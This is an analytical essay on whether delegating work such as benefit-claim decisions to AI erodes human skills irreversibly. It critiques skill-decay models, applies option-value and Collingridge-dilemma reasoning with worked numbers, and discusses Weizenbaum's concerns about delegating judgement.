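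The model also assumes that people know how well they would do without the AI, which an office that has stopped deciding claims by hand does not know. In one variation, Huang and Vishnoi let people misjudge the AI, and find that overestimating it makes skill loss more likely. In another, people learn something from reading the AI's output. With an AI skill of 0.9, decay of 2 and a learning strength of 1, those who delegate everything keep a skill of 0.3 instead of losing it all.

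### The claim that people cannot go back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim. They argue that once people have lost nearly all of a skill, taking the AI away would not restore it on any practical timescale. With the same letters for skill, delegation and the AI's skill, their equations are:

rate of change of s = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − d) − β × s × d

rate of change of d = d(1 − d) × [γ(a − s) + δ × d]

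Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when the AI outperforms them and when others delegate, and γ and δ are the strengths of these two effects. Social pressure can therefore keep skilled people delegating. When γ and δ are equal, as in the paper's simulations, a caseworker with a skill of 0.95 will delegate more and more to an AI with a skill of 0.85 if her office delegates over 10% of its claims, whereas in Huang and Vishnoi's model she would delegate less.

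The remaining symbol, ε, is the capacity to relearn when nobody has any skill left, for instance from training programmes or records. Park and colleagues compare skill loss to gene loss in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and lost most of its genes as its host took over their functions. The bacterium cannot regain those genes, but an office can hire a retired caseworker or read an old manual, so the comparison fits only where ε is close to zero.

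With the AI removed, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes α(s + ε)(1 − s). Recovery from no skill to half skill then takes about 4.6/α if ε is 0.01, and about 1.4/α if ε is 0.25. If ε is 0, recovery is impossible only from a skill of exactly zero. From a skill of 0.01, reaching half skill would still take about 4.6/α.

Park and colleagues nevertheless write that removing the AI does not restore a skill that has fallen below the saddle point, but this does not follow from their equations. The saddle point separates the two outcomes only while people remain free to delegate. Once the AI is gone, skill rises from any level above zero, at a speed that depends on α and ε.

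### Centuries or weeks

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but they give no learning rate or unit of time for this claim. In their supplement, they estimate that recovery from zero to half skill would take about 2,000 time units when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. That figure equals 1/(α × ε), a rough estimate based on the slow initial rate of learning. Because learning speeds up as skill returns, solving their equation gives only about 92 units.

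Their sensitivity analysis gives much shorter times, from 28.0 units when ε is 0.25 to 77.8 when ε is 0.01. They do not state the learning rate here either, but the numbers fit an α of 0.05 and a starting skill of 0.01. The longest time, 77.8 units, would be about a year and a half if the units were weeks, and most of a lifetime if they were years. The simulations replace 2% of the population at each step, which would suit steps of about a year, though they do not say so.

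The paper uses three different learning rates in different places, and they lead to very different recovery times:

| Source of the learning rate | α | Unit of time | From zero to half skill, ε = 0.01 | From zero to half skill, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when fitting four studies of skill loss | 1.0 | Session, week or month | 4.6 units | 1.4 units |
| Assumed in simulations | 0.05 | Not stated | 92 units | 29 units |
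| Fitted to national mathematics scores | 0.013 | Probably years | 352 units | 110 units |

Only the rate in the last row could support "centuries". Park and colleagues estimated it from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The rate describes how slowly the average scores of whole school systems change, so it is weak evidence of how fast trained adults would relearn a job. For comparison, the American warhead agency needed eight years to make Fogbank again.

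The model's fit to the scores looks better than it is. Park and colleagues report that it explains 95% of the variation with three parameters, while a simpler curve needs sixteen because each country has its own starting level. But their equation also needs a starting level for each country, which the count of three appears to omit. Countries also differ from one another much more than their scores change over time, so a model that starts each country at the right level will look accurate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show whether technology caused the declines.

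### What the forgetting rates rest on

The four studies in the table's first row provide no evidence about recovery either. Park and colleagues set the learning rate, α, to 1.0 but used a formula that contains only forgetting, so any other value would have fitted equally well. For each study, they estimated one forgetting rate from one figure. Such a fit always succeeds, as they concede, and the estimated rate is no more reliable than the figure.

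For schools, they treat the 17% gap in Bastani and colleagues' experiment as a decline over four sessions, although it mostly reflects students not learning the material to begin with. They also say that students with the tutor "recovered fully", but those students had never fallen behind.

For endoscopy, they correctly convert Budzyń and colleagues' figures into a relative decline of 21%. But they assume twelve weeks of continuous AI use, when the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. If the decline came from a change of habit, a model of gradual forgetting is the wrong one to use.

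For navigation, Park and colleagues convert Dahmani and Bohbot's correlation of −0.68 into a 30% loss of ability. A correlation measures how closely decline was associated with GPS use, not how much anyone declined. For aviation, they treat a finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. The average loss could be much smaller if a slight decline in every pilot had pushed 38% of them below the pass mark.

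The paper's best-known result is a threshold in AI skill above which human skill falls sharply. In simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, people's average skill stays above 0.8 as long as the AI's skill is below 0.8. Average skill ends at about 0.59 when the AI's skill is 0.85, and at 0.16 when it is 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85. They divided GPT-4's scores on four tests by those of human experts and calculated that it had reached the threshold by March 2023. They say that the threshold comes from the structure of the equations and remains a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

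The lower threshold may also depend on the skill people start with. In the equations without random variation, full skill remains a stable end state until the AI's skill reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary between end states. But every simulated person also starts with a skill of around 0.8 and delegates about 10% of tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. Starting points matter in any model with two end states, and the paper's supplement shows that the same settings can lead to different outcomes from different starting skills. An office whose staff began at 0.95 might have a higher threshold.

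### Compulsory practice

Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI. When the AI's skill is 0.9, average skill ends at 0.16 with no rule, 0.22 if people do 10% of tasks without AI, 0.31 at 20%, 0.42 at 30% and 0.53 at 40%.

The paper describes the 20% rule, equivalent to one day a week without AI, as preserving 92% more capability. That is correct when comparing a skill level of 0.31 with the rule to 0.16 without it, but people in the simulation started at about 0.8 and would still lose more than 60% of their skill. They would end up barely above 0.3, the level marked as collapse on one of the paper's charts. By these numbers, the office would need to work by hand two days a week to keep skill above 0.5.

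Random breakdowns have a similar effect, because they force people to practise. Average skill ends at 0.13 with an AI that never fails and at 0.35 with one that fails a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. An office could get the same practice from planned days of working by hand, without making claimants wait whenever the system failed. Caseworkers with a skill of 0.3 would make many mistakes on current claims, so they might do better to start with old claims that somebody has already decided correctly.

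The same rule helps even less in Huang and Vishnoi's model if decay is strong. People who always do 20% of their tasks by hand end up with a skill of 0.11 when Δ is 2, and 0.56 when Δ is 0.2. Nobody has measured Δ for deciding benefit claims, so the director can't use either model to work out how many days a week would be enough. But in Huang and Vishnoi's model, fixing the share also keeps people from drifting into delegating everything.

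Huang and Vishnoi also consider measures that leave people free to choose. One makes delegating each task less attractive, perhaps by requiring a form or rewarding people for doing the task by hand. If the AI's skill is 0.9 and the measure reduces the net benefit of delegating by 0.24, people respond to the AI as they would to one with a skill of 0.5. The share of tasks they can delegate at the saddle point then rises from about 5% to a third. However, people will do some tasks worse than the AI would have.

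### A model of general ability

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models general mental abilities instead of skill at a task. Its two human variables are fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other. A third variable, the capability of machines, can strengthen or weaken these links.

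AI can therefore raise both abilities, lower both, or raise one and lower the other. For example, AI might make people reason less on their own but help them turn their reasoning into knowledge. If the help is weaker than the harm, with each measured relative to the original effect, both abilities decline. If the help is between 1 and about 1.9 times as strong as the harm, knowledge improves but reasoning declines. Above that, both improve, because better knowledge also supports reasoning.

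In one scenario, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge so much that the stable state disappears, and both abilities then keep falling. As people approach this point, the time they take to recover from small setbacks rises from 28 years to 431.

Those times apply while the AI is still present. With machine capability set to zero, the model has a single stable state, and people move back towards it from any starting point. The characteristic recovery time in that case is about 20 years. Someone who starts at the point where the stable state with AI disappears would regain half of their lost knowledge in about twelve years. But Jolakoski and colleagues chose their parameters to give recovery times of roughly 20 to 60 years, so these figures reflect an assumption and are not evidence of how fast people recover.

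The model has no variable for delegation, so it cannot represent someone who decides to use AI less. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the effects of AI instead of fitting them to data, and they describe irreversible decline as an open empirical question. For the benefits office, the model is most relevant to whether relying on AI could weaken caseworkers' reasoning in general, making it harder for them to relearn anything.

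### Measurements that would tell the models apart

The models differ on which part of relearning is slow. In both task models, people with almost no skill learn slowly unless ε is large. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a different learning rule for people using AI, in which each gain is proportional to the skill still missing, so a complete beginner learns fastest. If practice without AI followed the same rule, having no skill left would be much less of an obstacle.

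Researchers could test this by withdrawing AI from people at different skill levels and giving them regular unaided tests. They would not need to know the learning rate beforehand, because they could compare how long different parts of the recovery took:

| Learning rule | Time from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | 1.8 times as long | 3.3 times as long |
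| Park and colleagues, ε = 0.01 | 1.8 times as long | About the same |
| Park and colleagues, ε = 0.25 | 1.3 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Gains proportional to missing skill | 1.2 times as long | 2.7 times as long |

The comparison is valid only if the test measures skill evenly across its range. A test of mostly easy claims would make the last part of the recovery look faster than it is.

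Huang and Vishnoi propose finding the boundary between the two end states by recording what share of tasks people delegate, giving them occasional tasks without AI, and running the AI alone on comparable tasks. Researchers could use these measurements to estimate Δ and κ and predict who would keep their skill. If two groups started close together on opposite sides of the predicted boundary and ended up with the same skill, the model would be wrong. Comparing offices where most people use AI with offices where few do could also show whether social pressure keeps skilled people delegating, as Park and colleagues assume. Testing whether any harm spreads, as Jolakoski and colleagues suggest, would also require measuring reasoning on problems unrelated to the job.

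None of these measurements would distinguish people who cannot go back from people who choose not to. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some staff to work without the AI for six months while the others remained free to use it. If only the first group regained the skill, the obstacle would be the choice to keep delegating. If neither group did, despite good teaching and feedback, that would be some evidence for the kind of loss Park and colleagues describe. The employer could then let everyone choose again and see whether those who had come to outperform the AI kept working without it.

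## Why losing the ability to reverse a choice counts as a cost

When the director of the benefits office bought the AI system, she did not know how often it would be wrong or how quickly her caseworkers would lose their skills. She could expect to know more in a few years, but if the handover was irreversible, she could not act on what she learned. Economists therefore treat irreversibility as a cost in addition to any harm the choice turns out to do.

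### Building on wild land

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked this out for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher (1997) gives a simple version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop the land now, develop it later, or leave it alone, but nobody can restore it once it is developed. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the land in its natural state, but will find out before the later decision.

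Analysts often replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and picked whichever option looked best. Fisher grants that this may seem irrational and admits to having done it himself. This method undervalues leaving the land alone, because a planner who waits can choose the better use once the benefits are known. On average, waiting to choose does at least as well as choosing once using averages, and it does better whenever the new information might change the choice.

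The difference is the *option value* of not developing yet. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, which distinguishes it from another concept that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value matters even to someone who doesn't mind risk. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, which are the OECD's conditions for adjusting a cost-benefit analysis to include it.

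Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment, and Fisher shows that the two arguments have the same mathematical form. A firm considering a new factory may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Waiting is valuable only because the firm will learn something while it can still decide whether to build.

### The benefits office in numbers

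Suppose the office could delegate all its claims, and that this would bring the office and its claimants a benefit of 10 now. Later, there is a 0.7 probability that delegation will bring another 10, and a 0.3 probability that it will bring a loss of 40 because the system gets difficult cases wrong and few people are left who can tell. The office will learn which outcome it faces just before the later period begins. Later benefits count as much as present ones, and deciding claims by hand has a value of 0.

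If the office delegates irrevocably, it gets 10 now and an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 later, so the choice is worth 5. Never delegating is worth 0, so a director who considered only these two options would delegate.

If she waits for the answer, she gives up the 10 now but delegates later only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than 5.

She would do even better by delegating now and keeping a way back. If going back prevents the later loss but subtracts 2, this option is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 16.4. If the 2 were subtracted whether or not she went back, it would be worth 15.

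If the director could learn nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth nothing, because she would later face the same average of −5 and decline. The option value is therefore 7. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. A director who ignored the chance to learn would value irrevocable delegation at 5. Subtracting the tax of 7 gives −2, so she would be right to wait.

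Hanemann's 1989 paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, when delegation can't be reversed, the chance to learn raises the best available result from 5 to 7, so the information is worth 2 overall. It is worth 7 to somebody who has already decided not to delegate yet.

If the bad outcome is a loss of 20 instead of 40, irrevocable delegation is worth 10 + 7 − 6 = 11 and beats waiting, which is still worth 7. The option value is still positive, at 6, but too small to change the decision. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly because another economist, Freeman, had confused the option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They add that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action. Irreversibility lowers an action's benefits,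 which the planner still weighs against its costs.

Waiting is better than delegating irrevocably if the expected loss it avoids is larger than the 10 it gives up now. That loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 in the first case and 0.3 × 20 = 6 in the second. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice, because the office gets it later either way.

| Choice | Bad outcome is −40 | Bad outcome is −20 | Bad outcome is −40, and the office can learn only by delegating |
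|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate irrevocably | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Wait for the answer | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Delegate with a way back that costs 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Keeping a way back gives the best result in every column, but only if the way back works. The warhead agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. An equally confident director might think she had chosen the option worth 16.4 when she had chosen the one worth 5. In that case, she would have done better to wait.

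She also has to notice the problem in time. If half of the later loss occurs before anyone finds out, delegating with a way back is worth 10.4. If four-fifths occurs, its value falls to 6.8, slightly below that of waiting. The cost of going back matters less than one might expect. Even if it were 30 instead of 2, the plan would still be worth 8.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting helps only if people can learn what they need to know without going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, which happens only if people go ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to discover how much oil is there. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think that most environmental decisions are more like the forest case than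 the oil case.

Both kinds of learning matter to the benefits office. It can measure the system's accuracy without delegating anything by running it on old claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided. But it cannot find out that way what happens to caseworkers who stop deciding claims. If that is the main uncertainty, the director learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0 and even irrevocable delegation, worth 5, is better.

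But she might find out by delegating only some of the claims. Suppose that irrevocably delegating a tenth of them would reveal the whole answer. The office would gain 1 now. If the news were good, it would delegate the rest and gain 10 later. If the news were bad, it would be stuck with a loss of 4. The expected value is 1 + 7 − 1.2 = 6.8, nearly as much as waiting would be worth if the answer arrived without any delegation. Fisher and Hanemann point out that, in general, the best amount of development depends on how much each further step reveals.

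A small trial can also be falsely reassuring. Caseworkers who delegate a tenth of their claims still decide the rest themselves, so they will probably keep their skills, and the director may conclude that delegation does no harm. She would learn more by having one team delegate all its claims for a year while the others carried on as before. The other teams could take the work back if the trial went badly.

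The case for holding back is also less certain when people can choose how much to commit than when the choice is all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this case holds in more situations than economists generally recognise. But it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Claimants who need this month's rent are in roughly that position.

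### Collingridge's dilemma

The office in the example either has a way back or doesn't, but in practice a way back often gets more expensive while people are still finding out whether they need it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

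His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the effects on air quality or on how people live. Later generations could see those effects, but by then too much else depended on cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology also gains supporters with an interest in keeping it, who obstruct attempts to control it.

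Suppose going back costs the benefits office 2 in the first year, 20 in the third and 50 in the fifth. If the office learns in the first year that the system is bad, delegating with a way back is worth 16.4, as before. If it learns in the third year, the plan is worth 11, even if no harm has occurred yet. If it learns in the fifth year, going back would cost more than the loss of 40 it would prevent, so the office would accept the loss and the plan would be worth only 5. Finding out early is therefore as useful as lowering the cost of going back.

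Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little cost. Genus and Stirling review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and list the features that he thought made technologies inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He preferred many small units to a few large ones and wanted to keep several technical options available. For benefits offices, this might mean signing short contracts, using more than one supplier and handing over one type of claim at a time.

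He also described a "hedging circle", in which precautions deepen dependence. Electricity planners expect demand to grow and build power stations in case it does. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which seems to confirm the forecast. Something similar could happen if the ministry saw that the AI system copes easily with complicated rules and wrote more of them. Nobody could then decide claims by hand at the old speed, even if they had kept all their old skills.

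Collingridge and the option-value economists disagree about how much people can know. The worked example requires a probability of failure, but Collingridge thought that decisions about new technologies are made under ignorance, where nobody can even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, replies that the inability to foresee a technology's effects undermines Collingridge's own advice. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor and correct it either. Mistakes are bound to happen, but they may be too small or too rare to justify the expense. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others,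 so advice to keep as many open as possible makes little sense. The important options to keep are the useful ones, and people need some ability to predict to recognise them.

Croy is right that deciding how much to spend on flexibility requires some knowledge, but it often requires less than a full forecast. Suppose that keeping staff trained costs the office 2, and taking the work back costs another 2 if delegation fails. If the office delegates irrevocably instead, failure costs it 40. Training is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 5%. The director might not know whether the chance is 10% or 40%, but either figure would justify the training. If training cost 12, the chance would have to exceed about 32%, and the right choice would depend on which figure was correct.

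Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He argues that when people know little about a new technology, they should develop several versions and make sure at least some are easy to correct. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, he thinks it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach.

### "Serious or irreversible damage"

Environmental law has a similar idea in the *precautionary principle*. Under the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This is weaker than it may sound, because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing, and the word "cost-effective" still allows governments to reject a measure as too expensive.

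Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions like this one quite sensible. He objects to stronger versions, which require regulation whenever harm is possible, even without good evidence. Every option usually carries some risk, so a strong version forbids them all. It would stop the benefits office both from buying an AI system that might wrongly refuse claimants and from keeping its old procedure, which takes a month in which someone may lose their home.

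The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, replies in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that the risks are not always equal. A country that saves energy to avoid drilling some offshore oil wells avoids a serious and irreversible danger and, the group says, takes on no appreciable risk. That last claim seems too strong, since some energy-saving measures have risks. Still, both choices can carry some risk without being equally risky.

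Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle, based on option value, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He proposes a separate principle for catastrophic risks. The option principle is more useful to the director than a ban because she could follow it by buying the AI system and paying to keep a trained team.

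In his 2018 paper, Sunstein describes the price of such an option as a premium for freezing the status quo and keeping flexibility while new information comes in. But freezing the status quo doesn't always keep flexibility. An office that refuses every new system may gain little flexibility if its veterans are about to retire and nobody wants to train for the old job.

### Losses from refusing a technology

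Refusing a technology can also cause permanent losses. If a claimant is evicted while waiting for a decision that software could have made the same day, the office cannot undo the eviction by buying the software later. If avoiding such delays raises the present benefit of delegating from 10 to 15, irrevocable delegation is worth 10, even with a possible loss of 40, while waiting is still worth 7.

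Investments in the old way of working can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which their owners cannot readily convert to another use. If the benefits office spends heavily on training sixty caseworkers just before a reliable AI system appears, it cannot get that money back either. So the option-value argument supports whichever course would be easier to change, which may not be the traditional method.

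Some of the losses from refusing are also hard to imagine beforehand. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, defend technologies that would make people more intelligent. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, deciding whether to acquire modern intelligence. The tribe might foresee some dangers but could hardly foresee literature, music or medicine. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty should count against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

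This is a fair objection to anyone who counts only unknown harms. But an office that waits two years to delegate loses two years of benefits, known and unknown, and can still gain the later ones, while an office that makes an irreversible mistake lives with it for much longer. The comparison changes if a temporary refusal is likely to become permanent, for example because the decision becomes a matter of political loyalty and nobody dares to reopen it.

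### Writing and farming

Two of the most important dependencies in history are practically irreversible, and few people regret them. The first is writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns about it through a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

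Thamus was at least partly right about memory, since most literate people today could not recite a long poem. Individuals can recover this ability quite well. Actors learn whole plays, and many Muslims memorise the entire Qur'an. But society could not reverse its dependence on writing, because courts, hospitals and scientists could not do their present work from memory, however well people trained it. Writing has been worth this dependence, and it also helps people recover other skills. The Navy, for example, still had a textbook on celestial navigation when it revived the skill.

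Farming is a less comfortable example. People in the Middle East began to farm more than ten thousand years ago, and people elsewhere took it up independently. Skeletons from several regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers who came before them. But an area of land can feed many more farmers than foragers, so populations grew. After enough generations, most people would have starved if everyone had returned to foraging. Later generations gained cities, medicine and much else, but the early farmers who were harmed did not live to benefit.

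These cases show that people should sometimes accept an irreversible dependence. Irreversibility can still be a cost in such cases, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Nor do the cases show that irrevocable choices are usually wise. In the worked example, irrevocable delegation turns out well seven times out of ten and is still worse than waiting. Someone who looked only at the offices where it went well would wrongly conclude that waiting was timid.

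The cases are also hard to judge without bias. Everyone alive today owes their existence to farming, and people who discuss the value of writing mostly do so in writing. Farming may have been worth it, but the approval of the people it produced is weak evidence that it was.

### Tying one's own hands

In the worked example, a free option to reverse the choice can only help, because the director uses it exactly when she should. Real people sometimes do better without an option. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go.

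The benefits office might have a similar reason to give up some control. If managers used to push their friends' claims through, the office could delegate decisions partly to make this impossible. It might also need to convince others that it won't reverse the decision to delegate. For example, a supplier may not adapt its software for a customer who could leave at any time.

In this example, people would have to misuse a way back often before they were better off without one. When the bad outcome is a loss of 20, irrevocable delegation is worth 11 and delegation with a way back is worth 16.4. Suppose the office sometimes panics after a newspaper story and abandons a system that works well. Each time, it loses the later benefit of 10 and loses another 2 by going back. The office would have to do this in almost two-thirds of the cases where the system works well before irrevocable delegation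 became the better choice.

People can also usually bind themselves without losing the ability to go back. The office could forbid managers to overrule individual decisions and still keep a team that can decide claims by hand. It could commit to its supplier for three years and then decide again. Odysseus's crew untied him once the ship was out of danger, and he would have been much worse off if they had been unable to.

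### Preferring what we already have

Some of the worry about losing old abilities may simply be *status quo bias*, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In a survey they describe, researchers offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose what they already had, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

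Bostrom and Ord propose the *reversal test* for detecting this bias. People who think that increasing something would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they think it would, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Suppose the director lets software decide 20% of claims and opposes raising this to 40%. She should ask whether she would like to reduce it to 10%. If not, she may prefer 20% only because it is the current level.

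Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to oppose a change in either direction. The United States might be better off with metric units but still have reason not to switch, because switching would be expensive. A change may also risk large losses for small gains. Irreversibility gives the director another possible reason, because one of her alternatives is harder to undo than the other. If she reduces the software's share to 10% and regrets it, she can raise it again next month. If she raises it to 40% and her staff lose skills, she may need years to restore them. She can therefore oppose a move in either direction without believing that 20% is ideal, though she needs some evidence that the skills would be hard to recover.

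Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*, meant to take such costs into account. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were originally. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take that as a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

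A benefits office could go through a similar sequence. A large local employer closes, claims double, and the office brings in AI to keep the waiting time at one month. When claims return to normal, the waiting time falls to a week, and nobody proposes removing the AI because claimants would have to wait a month again. By the same reasoning, the office should have brought it in even without the surge.

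But this conclusion follows only if using the AI did not make it harder to give up. The therapy in the poison story leaves people more capable, but the office's caseworkers may have lost skills during the surge, and the director may keep the AI because she can no longer manage without it. Her decision would then be a result of lock-in, and weak evidence of whether the office was right to adopt the AI.

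Bostrom and Ord say that their simpler test is less conclusive for very large changes, and moving from no delegation to complete delegation is about as large as a change can be. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof.

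Status quo bias also affects people after they have adopted a technology. The electricity customers preferred whatever service they already had, whether it was good or bad. A director who was reluctant to buy the AI system may be just as reluctant to give it up three years later, even when the evidence is against it. If so, the office could pay every year for training that keeps the choice reversible and never reverse it. A plan that seemed to be worth 16.4 would then be worth no more than irrevocable delegation minus the cost of the training.

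## Whether judgement and reasoning are a special case

A way back is worth paying for only if somebody can tell when to use it. In the last section's examples, the director learned that the AI system was bad, decided to leave it, and still had people who could do the work. An office that has delegated judgement might lose all of this at once. The argument runs as follows:

1. To reverse a delegation, people have to notice that it has gone wrong, want to change it, and be able to.
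2. Noticing, wanting and being able all depend on judgement.
3. Delegating judgement weakens judgement.
4. Delegating judgement can therefore remove the means of correcting that delegation.

Most delegations leave people able to notice when the tool is wrong. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may lose his sense of direction, but he can still read the sign when the device takes him to the wrong town.

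### Weizenbaum's warning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early version of the argument. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. According to *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), many users became convinced the program could feel empathy, which startled Weizenbaum and helped turn him into a critic of his own field.

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, contrasted two kinds of program. The first was like Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Someone who doubted one of its results could look up the underlying theory and dispute the theory. The second kind was the huge programs that governments and armies relied on, which teams had patched together over many years until they worked. By the time such a program came into use, most of the programmers had left and nobody understood the whole.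 People then made decisions by rules that no one could state. They could not safely change the rules, because any large modification would probably break the program. Too many people depended on the program to give it up.

Weizenbaum thought that responsibility disappeared as well. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the young Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author, and disagree. When a program had no identifiable author, he saw "no basis on which one can challenge" its output.

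In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Carr quotes, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so deeply into a structure that removing it would wreck the whole. He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. In his view, post-war society could have managed without computers, but it reorganised itself around them until it could no longer do without them.

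Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage. The result reads just as well, and Kelly thinks that printing improved us. He is right that a technology's being indispensable is not, by itself, a reason to object to it. But his substitution works much less well on the 1972 article. A printed book usually has an author, and a reader who doubts it can compare it with other books or publish a reply. Printing gave people more ways to challenge what they were told, and Weizenbaum feared that computers would do the opposite.

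Weizenbaum held this objection even though he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, as he wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He expected a computer's intelligence always to be alien to some human affairs, because it would learn about the world through different experiences from ours. Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes a related distinction between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and can include emotions.

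Weizenbaum would have refused to delegate some tasks to computers even if the delegation worked and people could undo it. He opposed psychotherapy by computer, for example, because he thought it would teach patients to see themselves as objects. This objection could be sound even if the one about self-correction fails.

He also wanted researchers to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and Downes gives his example as automatic speech recognition. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objected that almost any research worth applying would have side effects that nobody could foresee. That seems right, and a rule that forbids nearly everything does not help the director choose between two ways of deciding claims. Buchanan also found a test in Weizenbaum's book that is more useful to her, though Weizenbaum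 gave it only indirectly. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A caterer who has not multiplied on paper for twenty years might price a wedding for 240 guests at £18.50 each, which comes to £4,440. If she mistypes and her calculator shows £44,400, she sees the mistake at once, because 240 times 20 is only 4,800. If it shows £4,640, she sends the quote and overcharges the couple by £200.

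Someone who relies on a calculator and has lost the skill of exact multiplication can still spot an absurd answer by estimating. This works because estimating is much easier than exact multiplication and catches the largest errors, which are usually the ones that matter most.

Some errors in judging benefit claims are equally easy to spot. A caseworker who has forgotten most of the rules can still see a problem if the system refuses a claimant for earning £90,000 a month and the payslip shows £900. But when the system misreads the rule about people who sleep in two homes, the refusal letter looks like any other. To find that mistake, the caseworker has to decide the claim again, because a rough estimate wouldn't reveal it.

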